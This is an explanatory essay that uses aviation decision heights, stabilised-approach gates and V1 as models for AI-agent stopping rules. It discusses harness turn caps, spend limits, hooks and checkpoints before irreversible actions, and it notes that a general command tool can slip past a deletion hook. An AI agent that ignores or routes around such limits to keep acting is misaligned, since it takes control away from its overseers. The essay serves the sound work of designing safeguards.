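# Aviation decision heights and weather minimums as models for AI agents' stopping rules

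## What are decision heights and weather minimums, and what does an AI agent have in their place?

Decision heights and weather minimums are limits on landing an aircraft in poor visibility. Regulators, airport authorities and airlines set them before the flight, and the pilot reads them from a chart, so nobody has to work out in the last seconds how low the aircraft can safely go. If the runway or its lights are not in view at the decision height, or the weather is worse than the minimum, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away along a route shown on the same chart.

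Developers of AI agents face a similar problem. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Some agents now work alone for hours, and one that has made a mistake can keep spending money and altering files long after a person would have given up. A stopping rule is a condition, written before the run, for ending the work, pausing it or passing it to a person. Pilots have long worked under such rules, and have broken them often enough for safety researchers to study why, so aviation is a reasonable place to look for a model.

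### One approach, from 1,000 feet down

An instrument approach is a published path down to a runway that the pilot cannot yet see. On an instrument landing system, one radio signal, the localizer, keeps the aircraft in line with the runway, and another, the glide slope, gives the angle of descent. The lowest limits for Category I, the ordinary grade of this approach, are a decision height of 200 ft and a runway visual range of 2,400 ft, or 1,800 ft where the runway has centreline and touchdown zone lights, according to *Runway Visual Range (RVR)* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Runway visual range is visibility measured by instruments beside the runway. The FAA's *Arrival Procedures*, a section of its manual for pilots, converts 2,400 ft to half a mile.

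According to the FAA's *Approaches*, a handbook chapter on instrument flying, a three-degree descent loses 318 ft in each nautical mile. That figure implies that an airliner on that path at 140 knots passes 1,000 ft above the runway a little over three nautical miles from touchdown and reaches 200 ft about 65 seconds later. It is then some 3,800 ft short of the touchdown point and roughly 2,800 ft from the threshold, the near end of the runway. In 2,400 ft of visibility the pilot cannot see the threshold from there, but the approach lights leading up to it should be coming into view. If they are, about sixteen seconds of flight remain at that rate of descent, but if nothing is visible, the pilot climbs away.

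Better equipment allows lower limits. Category II approaches go down to 100 ft with an RVR of 1,200 ft, and the most demanding grades of Category III have no decision height. These operations need special approval from the regulator. The 200 ft case is the relevant one here.

### Altitude, height and floor

Charts give the limit in more than one form. Decision altitude (DA) is measured from mean sea level, and the pilot checks it against the pressure altimeter. Decision height (DH) is measured from the runway. If the runway's touchdown zone is 650 ft above sea level, a decision height of 200 ft is a decision altitude of 850 ft. For Category II and III approaches, crews measure their height above the ground with a radio altimeter.

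Approaches without an electronic glide path use a minimum descent altitude (MDA). The pilot may descend to the MDA and then fly level until the missed approach point, which the pilot finds by timing, a radio aid or a waypoint in the navigation system. The MDA is therefore a floor, while a decision altitude (DA) is the altitude at which the pilot must act. The FAA allows for a momentary dip below a DA because the aircraft keeps sinking briefly after the pilot begins to climb. Procedure designers leave obstacle clearance for that dip, but not for a pilot who drifts below an MDA.

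The minimum that applies can be higher than the printed one. Under US rules, the DA or MDA in force is the highest of those set for the procedure, the captain and the equipment in use. According to the FAA, some airline and charter captains with little experience on their aircraft type must add 100 ft to the height and half a mile to the visibility, so a minimum of 200 ft and half a mile becomes 300 ft and one mile. Cold air also raises the minimum, because it makes a pressure altimeter read too high. International guidance, reprinted in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's advisory manual on all-weather operations, the *AWO Implementation Manual* (2024), puts the correction at about 4 per cent of height for every 10°C below the standard temperature. At −5°C at sea level, 20 degrees below standard, the 200 ft limit rises to about 216 ft.

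European airlines set their own minimums using a method that must account for fourteen elements, including the aircraft's handling, the crew's experience, the runway lights and the obstacles in the climb-out. According to EASA, in practice a chart supplier provides most of the figures, and the airline checks for cases where its own aircraft, crews or approvals differ from the standard. So people who are not flying the approach put a good deal of judgement into a decision height beforehand.

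### What the pilot must have in order to go lower

The US rule is section 91.175 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government's online edition publishes as eCFR's *Takeoff and landing under IFR* (IFR means instrument flight rules). Paragraph (c) forbids a pilot to continue below the DA or DH, or to go below the MDA, unless all of the following hold:

- The aircraft is continuously in a position to land on the intended runway at a normal rate of descent and with normal manoeuvres. For airline and charter flights, that descent must also bring the wheels down inside the touchdown zone.
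- The flight visibility, meaning what the pilot can see from the cockpit, is no less than the figure for the approach.
- The pilot can distinctly see and identify at least one item from a list of ten. The list runs from the approach lights through the threshold and its markings to the runway itself.

A pilot who sees only the approach lights may descend no lower than 100 ft above the touchdown zone. To go lower, the pilot must also see the red bars at the end of the lighting or something else on the list. This limit fits the geometry of the earlier example well. At 100 ft the threshold is only about 900 ft ahead, so a pilot who still cannot see it in 2,400 ft of visibility has good reason to doubt the visibility, the aircraft's position, or both.

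If any of the conditions fails at the decision height, or at any moment from there to touchdown, the pilot must immediately fly a missed approach, the climb that the chart describes. Seeing the runway once is therefore not enough. In *Three Key Things*, a legal briefing from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the attorney Kathy Yodice gives the example of a pilot who sees a runway reference, loses it and continues, which the rule does not permit. She adds that the weather at the minimum often seems to be clearing, and that pilots are reluctant to climb away from a landing that looks possible.

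A missed approach is safe because it is planned from a set starting point. Procedure designers assume that the climb begins at the DA or DH, or at the missed approach point for an approach with an MDA, and that the aircraft gains at least 200 ft per nautical mile unless the chart gives a steeper figure. The FAA tells pilots to check in advance that the aircraft can do this. A pilot who starts the climb lower is no longer assured of clearing the hills and masts ahead. Delay can therefore make the missed approach itself unsafe, which is a better argument for a fixed height than any general appeal to caution.

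### Weather below the minimum

Weather minimums apply well before the decision height, which comes at the end of the descent. Commercial flights must meet the same minimums at several points, judged by newer information each time. US airline and charter flights may not depart for a destination unless reports or forecasts show the weather at or above landing minimums at the time of arrival. Their crews check again in the air, and may not fly past the final approach fix, where the last segment of the approach begins, if the latest report is below the minimum. At the decision height, pilots rely on what they can see instead of the report.

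In Europe and the United Kingdom, the weather check in the air is the approach ban. The current British version, the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAT.OP.MPA.305 Commencement and continuation of approach*, prohibits a commercial aeroplane from continuing below 1,000 ft above the aerodrome if the reported visibility or the controlling runway visual range (RVR) is less than the minimum. If the decision height is above 1,000 ft, the ban applies at the start of the final segment. The controlling RVR should be the reading at the touchdown end of the runway. If that reading is missing, EASA has crews use the midpoint reading instead.

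The ban holds even when the pilot can see the runway from above 1,000 ft. A pilot evidently questioned this through CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports. The CAA replied that pilots had lost sight of the runway in the last stages of an approach, when visibility near the ground was poorer than it had looked from higher up. It also pointed to an exception that lets the crew continue if the reported figure drops below the minimum once the aircraft is already under 1,000 ft. US charter rules in the eCFR contain a similar exception for a crew that has begun the final segment when the worse report arrives.

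The rules for private flying in the United States are looser. A private pilot may start an approach and fly it down to the minimum even when the reported weather is below the limit. Pilots call this taking a look. The three conditions still apply at the minimum, but the pilot estimates the visibility. Yodice warns that the FAA could later use the reported weather to dispute that estimate, although she thinks the view from the cockpit would carry the most weight. The European ban also covers private pilots. An older British text, *NCO.OP.210 Commencement and continuation of approach*, lets the pilot begin the approach whatever the report, then applies a limit when the reported figure is too low.

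### The parts of the rule

Both the decision height and the approach ban come apart into the same six pieces.

| Part | Decision height (US, Category I) | Approach ban (UK, commercial aeroplanes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 200 ft above the touchdown zone | 1,000 ft above the aerodrome |
| Measured quantity | Aircraft's position, flight visibility, sight of a listed reference | Controlling RVR or reported visibility |
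| Threshold | Normal landing possible, 2,400 ft, at least one reference | The minimum for that approach and operator |
| Default action | Published missed approach | Descend no further |
| Who decides | The pilot, by eye | The pilot, bound by the reported figure |
| Record | Radio call to air traffic control; weather reports for comparison | The reported figure itself |

Decision heights and approach bans differ mainly in who decides. At the decision height, the pilot judges whether the required view is there, within rules that other people set. Under the approach ban, the pilot has little to judge, because the visibility reading comes from an instrument on the ground and the pilot's opinion of it does not matter. In both cases, the pilot does not have to justify the default action. For example, a pilot who lacks the required view at the decision height goes around without having to show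 that landing would be dangerous, and may then ask for another approach or a different airport.

The record is the weakest part for private pilots. They have to report a missed approach to air traffic control, which leaves a trace, but if they land in weather below the minimum, the only record may be their own estimate of visibility. For commercial crews, the ground instrument provides a visibility reading that others can check.

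### The agent's loop

An AI agent has no runway, and its surroundings are mostly counts kept by software. The model itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around it, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and keeps the counts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how one harness works in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The harness sends the model the task, the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far. The model responds with text, requests to use tools (such as reading a file or running a command), or both. The harness runs the tools and sends back the results, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a response that contains no tool request.

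Each pass through this cycle is a step, which Anthropic calls a "turn". In an example from the documentation, an agent repairs failing tests in a program. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence of text. Because one turn can include several actions, as the third does here, a cap on turns does not limit how many actions an agent takes on the files or accounts it can reach.

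Every turn uses tokens, the units of text that companies bill for when someone uses a model. A budget is a cap on tokens, money, time, steps or retries. In this kit the developer can set a maximum number of turns and a maximum spend in dollars. Both are optional, whereas an airline crew has a minimum for every instrument approach it flies. Without these limits, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. Anthropic considers that fine for well-defined tasks but risky for open-ended ones such as "improve this codebase", and it recommends setting a budget by default for agents in live use.

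A run can end in four ways.

The agent can end the loop itself by giving an answer that contains no tool request. The harness checks only whether there is a tool request, so the loop closes whether the answer reports success or admits that the agent could not proceed.

*It reaches a limit.* The harness then ends the run and marks the result as an error, with the type of limit. Spending can slightly exceed a dollar cap because the harness receives the cost of a response only when the response arrives. The response that exceeds the cap still completes, and any subagents (helper agents that the main one has started) can add to the total before they stop. Like the dip below a decision altitude, this overshoot is predictable, and Anthropic advises developers to leave headroom for it.

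After a crash, the harness issues a final result whose cost figures may show zero, so the record is least reliable for the runs that most need explaining.

*A person intervenes.* Depending on the settings, the harness either asks a human to approve certain actions before it runs them or never asks, a mode that Anthropic reserves for isolated environments. If the person refuses, the model receives a message that the action was denied and typically tries another way or reports that it is stuck. To be certain of ending the run, the person has to stop the program.

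Developers can also write a stopping rule into the agent's instructions, such as "give up after three failed attempts". This is a stated rule, and it depends on the model to apply it. A turn cap is an enforced rule, because the harness applies it whatever the model produces. Hooks, Anthropic's name for small pieces of code that run before each action and can block it, are also enforced. Unlike a limit on a pilot's chart, a stated rule can be lost partway through the task. The model works from a limited window of text, and when a long run fills it, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so a limit that appears only in the opening prompt may be gone before it is needed. It advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

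In the test-repair example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit, with nothing fixed. A cap of three would have let the agent make the repair and see the tests pass, but the harness would then have cut it off before its closing sentence and recorded the run as an error. A developer who looked only at that result would think the repair had failed. The harness keeps the session's identifier, so a person can later reopen the run with its full history. But unless the developer has built one, the agent has no procedure to follow at the limit, as a pilot does on a missed approach, for undoing a half-made change or recording where it stopped.

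## How often do pilots respect preset gates, and why do they continue past them?

Airlines add their own check, called a gate, before the decision height. At a set height above the airport, the aircraft must already be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it is not, the crew must break off the landing and go around. The gate is company policy, whereas the rule at the decision height is law, and most crews who fail the gate land anyway.

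### What the gate requires

The stabilised-approach gate usually stands at 1,000 ft above the airport in cloud and at 500 ft in clear air. Each airline writes its own limits. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, a simulator study by the FAA and the US space agency NASA, list typical ones:

| Quantity | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Position left or right of the runway line | Half a dot to one dot on the localizer |
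| Position above or below the glide slope | One dot |
| Speed | From 5 knots below the reference landing speed to 10 or 20 knots above it |
| Descent rate | 1,000 ft a minute |
| Engine power | Above idle and suited to the speed and conditions |
| Configuration | Wheels down, flaps set for landing, spoilers armed |
| Bank | Under 25 degrees, with wings level at 300 to 500 ft |

A dot is a mark on the cockpit display that shows how far the aircraft has strayed from the radio beam. Spoilers are panels that reduce the wing's lift after touchdown. The airliner in the earlier example descends at about 740 ft a minute, so the limit of 1,000 ft a minute leaves some room for corrections.

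Most airlines require the crew to go around if the aircraft breaches even one limit at the gate. The crew must also go around if the aircraft becomes unstable below the gate, whether at 200 ft or while floating above the runway. They can do so until they select reverse thrust on the ground.

### How many crews go around

The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation ran a project on why crews ignore the rule to go around from an unstable approach. Its final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), estimates that 3.5 to 4 per cent of all approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 per cent of these to a landing. In 10,000 approaches, that means 350 to 400 unstable ones and only 10 to 20 resulting go-arounds. The Foundation usually summarises this as crews complying about 3 per cent of the time.

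In another data set from the project, analysts counted go-arounds of every kind in recordings from almost 500,000 airline flights and found one in about 340 approaches, or 29 in 10,000. Even if all 29 had followed unstable approaches, pilots would have gone around in only 7 or 8 per cent of such cases. This is a rough upper limit because the figures cover different groups of flights, but it makes the 3 per cent figure hard to dismiss as a counting error.

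The true rate could be lower still. Many airlines' monitoring software reports an approach only when the crew has breached more than one limit, although written policy requires a go-around after just one. The software therefore leaves out many approaches with a single small breach, when crews are presumably least inclined to go around.

The figures are also old. Blajev and Curtis took them from earlier work, including a review from 2011. Campbell and colleagues repeat Blajev and Curtis's 3 per cent without measuring it again. Some agencies that track compliance told the project off the record that their rates had long stayed between 3 and 5 per cent.

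Newer publications show that the problem persists, but they give no new compliance rate, so they cannot settle whether crews go around more often now than in 2011. An unstable approach contributed to 26 per cent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020, according to *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. The proportion of unstable approaches rose sharply in April 2020, when air traffic had collapsed, and began to climb again that November. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the side or end of the runway, were one of the two most common kinds of accident in 2024, according to IATA (2025). *Unstabilised approaches*, a note by the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA on reports from 2024, gives the example of a crew who leave the glide path in a storm, continue with large corrections and land so hard that mechanics have to check the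 landing gear.

### What pilots said about their own decisions

The Foundation commissioned two online surveys from the Presage Group, the firm where Curtis works. The pilots' survey received 2,340 complete responses from around the world. About two thirds of the respondents were captains, and the median respondent had flown 10,000 hours. Each pilot recalled either their most recent go-around or their most recent landing from an unstable approach, and answered questions about the minutes before the decision.

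A plain comparison of pilots who went around with pilots who landed would mix up the person and the situation, because cautious pilots may simply go around more. Just over half of the respondents had done both within the previous five years. The researchers assigned these pilots at random to recall either a go-around or a landing, so that any difference should come from the occasion and not from the type of pilot. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher means more, the two groups answered as follows:

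| Question | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
|---|---|---|
| How risky or unmanageable was the instability? | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| How strong was the gut feeling of threat? | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| How well could you anticipate a go-around? | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| How confident were you of flying a go-around well? | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| How tired were you? | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Do you agree with your company's policy? | 4.29 | 4.24 |

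Pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed most, by far, in how much risk they perceived. Those who landed had thought they could handle the instability. Fatigue and doubts about their own flying explain little, since the groups barely differed on either. Pilots in both groups said company pressure to land influenced them very little.

The comparison calls for caution because random assignment makes the pilots comparable, but not the occasions they recalled. Wind shear, a wet or icy runway and poor visual reference were all more common among the go-arounds. Knowing the outcome may also have shaped pilots' memories, so that those who went around remember more danger than those who landed without trouble. Pilots recalling a go-around made up 16 per cent of the sample, and those recalling a landing made up 36 per cent. If the researchers intended an even split, many pilots in the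 go-around group must have dropped out, which would weaken the comparison.

### Why they continue

Low awareness of risk is the best-supported reason Blajev and Curtis give, and the landings themselves probably reinforce it. Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach mostly described the landing as normal and rarely reported a long or hard touchdown or poor control on the runway. Many regretted the decision afterwards, and on the same scale they gave an average of 4.15 to the statement that they should not have made it. Yet fewer than half said the event had changed their views on unstable approaches. Blajev and Curtis call this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a breach as routine because nothing bad has followed from it. The term is familiar from studies of the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

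Communication between pilots also matters. Of the pilots who went around, 56 per cent recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. Fewer than half of the pilots who landed had discussed a go-around. They were also more likely to feel that the crew wanted to land, and less comfortable challenging a colleague or being challenged. A first officer with a few hundred flight hours may notice that the speed is too high but say nothing to a captain with 15,000.

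The evidence that pilots find the criteria unrealistic is weaker. Pilots in the survey thought the aircraft should be on its path by about 800 ft, but that they could correct speed and descent rate until about 500 ft, which is later than a 1,000 ft gate allows. Pilots might also infer that late corrections are safe from the Foundation's older advice on circling approaches, where the pilot manoeuvres by eye to reach the runway. That advice let the crew level the wings as late as 300 ft. But the pilots who had landed from an unstable approach still mildly agreed with their company's policy, and Campbell and colleagues found that 34 of the 36 pilots in their first experiment were satisfied with their own airline's criteria. Disagreement with the rule may partly be an excuse that pilots form after breaking it, as Blajev and Curtis themselves suggest.

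Managers do little to counter this. The second survey went to airline managers who set go-around policy or supervise daily flying. Of the 880 people who opened it, 164 finished and 128 qualified. Only 34 of them estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their estimates averaged 20 per cent. Managers' answers for their own airlines averaged 34 per cent, and the figures reported from their airlines' flight data averaged 44 per cent. Blajev and Curtis could not check these answers, but they think it unlikely that so many airlines were doing ten times better than the industry.

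More than a third of managers disagreed that they debrief every crew that breaks the policy, although at some airlines someone else may do this. Fewer than half of the pilots believed their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach, and only 3 to 7 per cent believed it reprimanded crews for going around. Pilots therefore had little reason to fear punishment for either choice.

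### Whether the gate is in the right place

If nearly all pilots break a rule and still land safely, the rule may be at fault. Go-arounds are also risky, so forcing more of them would not necessarily improve safety. One in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel, but crews are more likely to report a go-around that went badly. In the recordings of routine flights, pilots exceeded the maximum speed for extended flaps in 2.4 per cent of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4 per cent in larger jets, though this is only one of the things that can go wrong.

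Pilots get little practice at going around in service. A short-haul pilot may do it once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once in two or three years. The project also reviewed a non-random sample of 64 go-arounds from accident and incident investigations between 2000 and 2012. The reviewers judged 43 of them risky. In 34 of these the pilots had mishandled the manoeuvre, and failing to start the climb properly was twice as common as losing the path or control afterwards. A late decision preceded 39 per cent of the high-risk cases and 8 per cent of the moderate ones. This supports an early gate, because a crew that waits to see whether the approach improves may have to go around lower and faster, and may be taken by surprise.

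If crews obeyed the gate every time, go-arounds would rise from about 29 to roughly 400 per 10,000 approaches, and controllers would have to fit all of those aircraft back into the traffic. Blajev and Curtis accept the trade-off and say that a crew should go around only when continuing is the riskier choice.

In a Foundation study covering 16 years, 52 per cent of landing excursions followed a stable approach, and the aircraft became unstable only in the landing itself. The gate cannot catch these cases, which counts against it. However, stable approaches make up about 96 per cent of all approaches. The other 4 per cent account for 48 per cent of the excursions, which implies that an unstable approach is more than twenty times as risky as a stable one. This calculation combines figures from separate studies, and bad weather can cause both the instability and the excursion. Even if the true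 ratio is much lower, the gate does pick out the more dangerous approaches.

It is less certain how many accidents better compliance would prevent. Blajev and Curtis suggest that going around could have prevented about half of all accidents, multiplying the 65 per cent that happen in approach and landing by the 83 per cent of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided. The excursion figure may not hold for other approach and landing accidents, and analysts who already know that an aircraft crashed can easily conclude that the crew should have gone around. Studies also disagree on how much unstable approaches contribute to accidents. The Foundation found that 37 per cent of overruns, in which the aircraft runs off the far end of the runway, followed a stable approach, whereas a Boeing analysis of overruns from 2003 to 2010 found 68 per cent. In IATA's count for 2016 to 2020, unstable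 approaches contributed to 14 of 70 runway and taxiway excursions, but to 15 of 28 hard landings.

### Moving the last gate to 300 ft

The Foundation proposed separating the check from the decision. Crews would check the aircraft at 1,000 ft and again at 500 ft, say aloud what was wrong and correct it. They would have to go around only for a breach at 300 ft. Campbell and colleagues tested this scheme in three experiments with airline crews in full flight simulators.

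In the first experiment, 36 pilots began each run at 500, 300 or 100 ft with the aircraft too fast, too high, sinking too quickly or off to one side. They had to land every time, whatever they thought of the approach, so that the researchers could measure how each error at each height affected the landing. A good landing meant touching down 1,000 to 2,000 ft past the threshold, close to the centreline, and sinking at no more than 6 ft a second. The second experiment used 24 different pilots and added crosswinds, poorer visibility and a shorter runway.

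Pilots could generally correct an error present at 500 or 300 ft. Across the range of errors tested at those heights, the predicted touchdown point moved by at most about 100 ft along the runway and 2 ft sideways. The same kinds of error at 100 ft moved it by up to about 500 ft along the runway and, in one aircraft type, 20 ft sideways. Campbell and colleagues concluded that 100 ft was too low for a final gate and that 300 ft would work about as well as 500 ft.

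The third experiment let crews decide whether to go around. The 24 pilots from the second experiment came back the next day and flew 768 approaches. Each approach was stable at 1,000 ft, and in most of them the simulator then pushed the aircraft off its speed or path below 500 ft. The pilots, who knew the new rule, went around in 416 approaches (54 per cent). More than half of those go-arounds began above 300 ft, so many crews did not use the extra time the rule gave them.

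Afterwards, fourteen pilots found the criteria acceptable and ten did not. Half would have changed the 300 ft height, and several of the objectors thought it too low or saw no good reason to move the gate at all. The most consistent request was to require that the engines be above idle, so that power is readily available for a climb. Campbell and colleagues added this requirement, and their final list at 300 ft has five items: speed between the target and 10 knots above it, less than one dot of error on the glide slope, less than one dot on the localizer, no alert from the terrain warning system, and engines above idle.

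Fixed limits caused problems even in the simulator. Most Boeing 737 crews who broke the criteria and landed were only one or two knots too fast, and their landings looked no different from stable ones. In the Airbus A330, the most common breach was on the glide slope, possibly because pilots were following lights beside the runway that give a slightly different path from the radio beam. Many pilots wanted the rule to allow momentary deviations. Pilots' risk ratings also varied widely. On a 20-point scale, one pilot's average for the runs was 1.3 and another's was 15.

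The experiments support the claim that a crew can recover from a moderate error at 300 ft. They do not show that a go-around begun at 300 ft is as safe as one begun at 500 ft, because the researchers measured touchdowns and left the risks of the go-around to later work. The airliner in the earlier example would have only eight seconds between the 300 ft gate and a decision height of 200 ft. The pilots flew by hand, without passengers or a schedule, and after a few runs they could anticipate the errors. The evidence for using the same criteria in all weather is also weak. Campbell and colleagues report that wind affected touchdown more than any other variable in the second experiment, yet they conclude that wind and visibility had a small effect.

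### What is known about the decision height itself

All of these compliance figures concern the stability gate, which is a separate check from the decision height. A crew can pass the stability gate and then continue below the decision height without seeing the runway, or fail the gate and then see the runway clearly. Most of the unstable approaches in the survey took place in good weather, where the decision height hardly matters, so the 97 per cent figure does not measure how often pilots ignore decision heights.

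The Foundation's project has some evidence on crews descending below minimums, mostly from accidents. In its review of 64 go-arounds, high-risk cases were more likely than moderate ones to involve a breach of the decision altitude or minimum descent altitude. A serious breach of the landing minimums was a particular precursor of the nine fatal accidents in which the crew then tried to go around. These cases support the earlier point about climbs that begin too low. A collection of accidents and incidents leaves out the crews who went below the minimum and landed safely, so it can't be used to calculate how often crews do this.

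Flight recordings also don't establish how often pilots descend below the minimum without the required view. Crews began 15 per cent of go-arounds below 200 ft, the Category I limit, but many may have had the runway in view and gone around for another reason, such as a gust. The survey provides more direct evidence. About one in ten pilots who recalled landing from an unstable approach listed insufficient visual reference among the conditions. Some of them may have gone below the minimum without the required view, while others may have lacked it higher up and gained it in time.

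### Automatic alerts and compliance targets

Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the single most effective way to improve go-around decisions, and they want airlines that can install them to make that a priority. They do not expect urging pilots to comply to change much. With an alert, a junior pilot does not have to contradict a senior one, and neither has to judge whether the speed is bad enough to mention. The model is the terrain warning system, which repeats its call until the danger has passed. In AI-agent terms, the go-around would remain a stated rule, because the pilot could still ignore the alert, but software would measure whether the approach was unstable.

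The recommendation follows from the surveys' findings about perception and silence in the cockpit. The surveys did not compare crews with and without alerts, so the size of the alerts' benefit is a guess.

For aircraft without such a system, Blajev and Curtis propose that the pilots imitate one. The pilot who is not making the decision would call the approach stable or unstable every time, since silence can mean either that all is well or that somebody missed a problem. After an "unstable" call at 500 ft, that pilot would repeat the call every 100 ft until the crew fixed the problem or reached a set point, where the call would become "go around". The deciding pilot would answer "continue" rather than "landing", because saying "landing" can settle the decision too early.

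Blajev and Curtis advise managers to find out the airline's actual compliance rate, set a target for it and look into every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Before setting the target, they would remove criteria that catch very low-risk approaches, since it would otherwise produce go-arounds more dangerous than the landings they replace. They would also let crews agree to looser limits in the briefing before descent, under company guidelines, when the runway is long and dry. A high rate seems possible, since a couple of airlines told the project privately that their crews went around on almost every unstable approach.

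## Which agent stopping rule corresponds to which flight rule?

The decision height and the stability gate both apply in the last minutes of a flight. Crews also have limits for take-off, fuel and getting out of a failed landing, and each has a plausible counterpart in an agent's work. There seems to be no established way to pair the two sets of rules, so the pairs below are a proposal, and some are much more convincing than others.

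### Weather minimums and the conditions for starting

A US airline pilot may not begin an instrument take-off when the reported weather is below the minimums in the airline's operating approval. According to LegalFix's copy of *§ 121.651*, this holds regardless of any clearance from air traffic control, and the weather report must come from the National Weather Service or another approved source.

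A user who types "go ahead" clears the agent to act, as a controller clears a pilot, but that doesn't show that a backup exists or that the disk has room. The harness should test those conditions before the model takes its first step.

A missing reading should count as a failed check. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPO* (2022), guidance for specialised flying, a pilot without a visibility report should take off only after determining that the visibility along the runway meets the minimum. Similarly, a harness that cannot read the free disk space should refuse to start.

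EASA also bases take-off minimums on what the pilot needs to see during a rejected take-off and during a take-off continued after an engine failure. Similarly, an agent's start conditions should cover recovery as well as the task itself. An agent that has permission to alter a database but not to restore it should not begin.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a condition fails after a run has started, a case the charter rule in the eCFR covers for later weather reports. The age of a backup probably matters only at the start of a run, but a rising error rate in the live system matters throughout.

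The comparison is weakest on difficulty. Visibility is a fairly direct measure of how hard the landing will be, and EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2022) gives forecasters a target for predicting it: the visibility observed at an airport should be within 30 per cent of the forecast in 80 per cent of cases. A developer who wants an agent to refuse tasks that are too hard would need a forecast of difficulty with a known error. Without one, start conditions can cover the agent's surroundings but give little indication of whether it can do the work.

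### Decision height and the checkpoint before an irreversible action

At the decision height, the pilot climbs away unless the required visual references are in sight. The equivalent for an agent is a checkpoint just before an action that is hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting records, sending money or emailing customers. The agent should not act unless the harness finds the listed evidence. If the agent may continue unless something looks wrong, the checkpoint depends on somebody recognizing the problem, and most crews on unstable approaches did not think the problem was serious.

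The best place for the checkpoint is the last point at which the agent can still back out completely. Waiting until then gives the harness more to test, just as a pilot can see more after descending.

A hook in Anthropic's kit can enforce this kind of checkpoint, but only if the dangerous action has its own name. Many coding agents have a general tool that runs any command a person could type, and the agent can use it to list files or to erase them. The harness would then have to recognise every way of writing a deletion. It is safer to block that route and give the agent a separate tool for deleting, so that the harness can always detect when the agent has reached its decision height.

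An agent must keep testing after it passes the checkpoint, just as a pilot must keep the required visual references in sight below the decision height. An agent that deletes 5,000 records in 50 batches needs a test between batches as well as one at the start.

Some evidence from private jets suggests that later checks help. The trade magazine FlightGlobal describes Safe to Land, a programme for pilots who own Cessna jets, which sets mandatory triggers for a go-around all the way to touchdown, including drift from the centreline. The owners' group had no runway excursions after the programme began. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from a training company involved in the programme and doesn't include a count of flights.

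A flight has one landing, but an agent may take dozens of irreversible actions in a single run. A checkpoint before each one would make the agent very slow or train people to approve without reading. Unlike the designers of flight procedures, the developer therefore has to choose which actions need a decision height.

### V1 and the point after which stopping is worse

V1 is a speed that the crew calculates before take-off. The US definition, in eCFR's *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols*, has two halves:

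- V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action, such as braking or reducing thrust, to stop within the accelerate-stop distance. This is the distance the aircraft needs to speed up and then come to a halt.
- V1 is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after the critical engine has failed and still reach the required height within the take-off distance.

A pilot who loses an engine below V1 stops. Above V1, the pilot continues, because there may not be enough runway left to stop and the aircraft can climb on the remaining power.

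The V1 calculation includes the pilot's reaction time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), V1 must be at least the speed at which the engine fails plus the speed gained before the pilot's first action. If an engine fails at 140 knots and the aircraft gains 3 knots while the pilot reacts, V1 must be at least 143 knots.

A pilot who only starts to decide at V1 will brake after it, so an article from the Flight Safety Foundation mocks the FAA, the US accident investigators and several of their foreign counterparts for calling V1 the "takeoff decision speed".

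Agents have delays like this too, which is why their spending can overshoot a dollar cap. If an agent must stay within a limit, its stopping point has to be set low enough to leave room for at least one more full turn.

The V1 rule also shows that stopping can be a mistake. In Gallagher's *Critical decision-making under pressure* (2026), the aviation adviser Bertrand de Courville says that pilots in the early jet age learned to react at once to an engine failure. They often rejected take-offs at high speed, sometimes after V1, because of a strange noise, a vibration or a minor alert, and ran off the end of the runway in aircraft that could have flown.

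Manufacturers and airlines responded with four changes:

- Aircraft suppress alerts that are not critical during the fast part of the take-off.
- Procedures limit high-speed rejections to a few clearly defined failures.
- A synthetic voice calls V1, because startled pilots often missed the call or made it late.
- Pilots take their hands off the thrust levers at V1, so that they cannot cut the power by reflex.

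De Courville reports a dramatic fall in overruns after rejected take-offs, but gives no figures and does not separate the effects of the four changes. The problem was that crews stopped when they should have continued, the reverse of the problem at the stability gate. A developer who tells an agent to stop whenever it is in doubt could recreate this problem in any task with a stage that the agent should not leave half done.

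Suppose an agent is moving money between two accounts and has debited one but not credited the other. Stopping there leaves the customer short, and a turn cap or timeout could end the run at that point because these limits track only turns or elapsed time. To prevent this, the harness should check that enough budget remains to finish a stage before starting it. After that, only a short list of serious failures should interrupt the stage.

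Landing has a similar point, when a pilot selects reverse thrust. A go-around after that is unsafe because the reversers may not close evenly. In Copenhagen in 2022, a reverser stayed open during a late go-around and the crew nearly lost control. De Courville warns that one pilot may call for a go-around without knowing that the other has already selected reverse. Similarly, a person may press stop without knowing that an agent, or one of its subagents, is in the middle of a stage that it must finish. The harness should therefore show everyone who can stop the run whether it is in such a stage.

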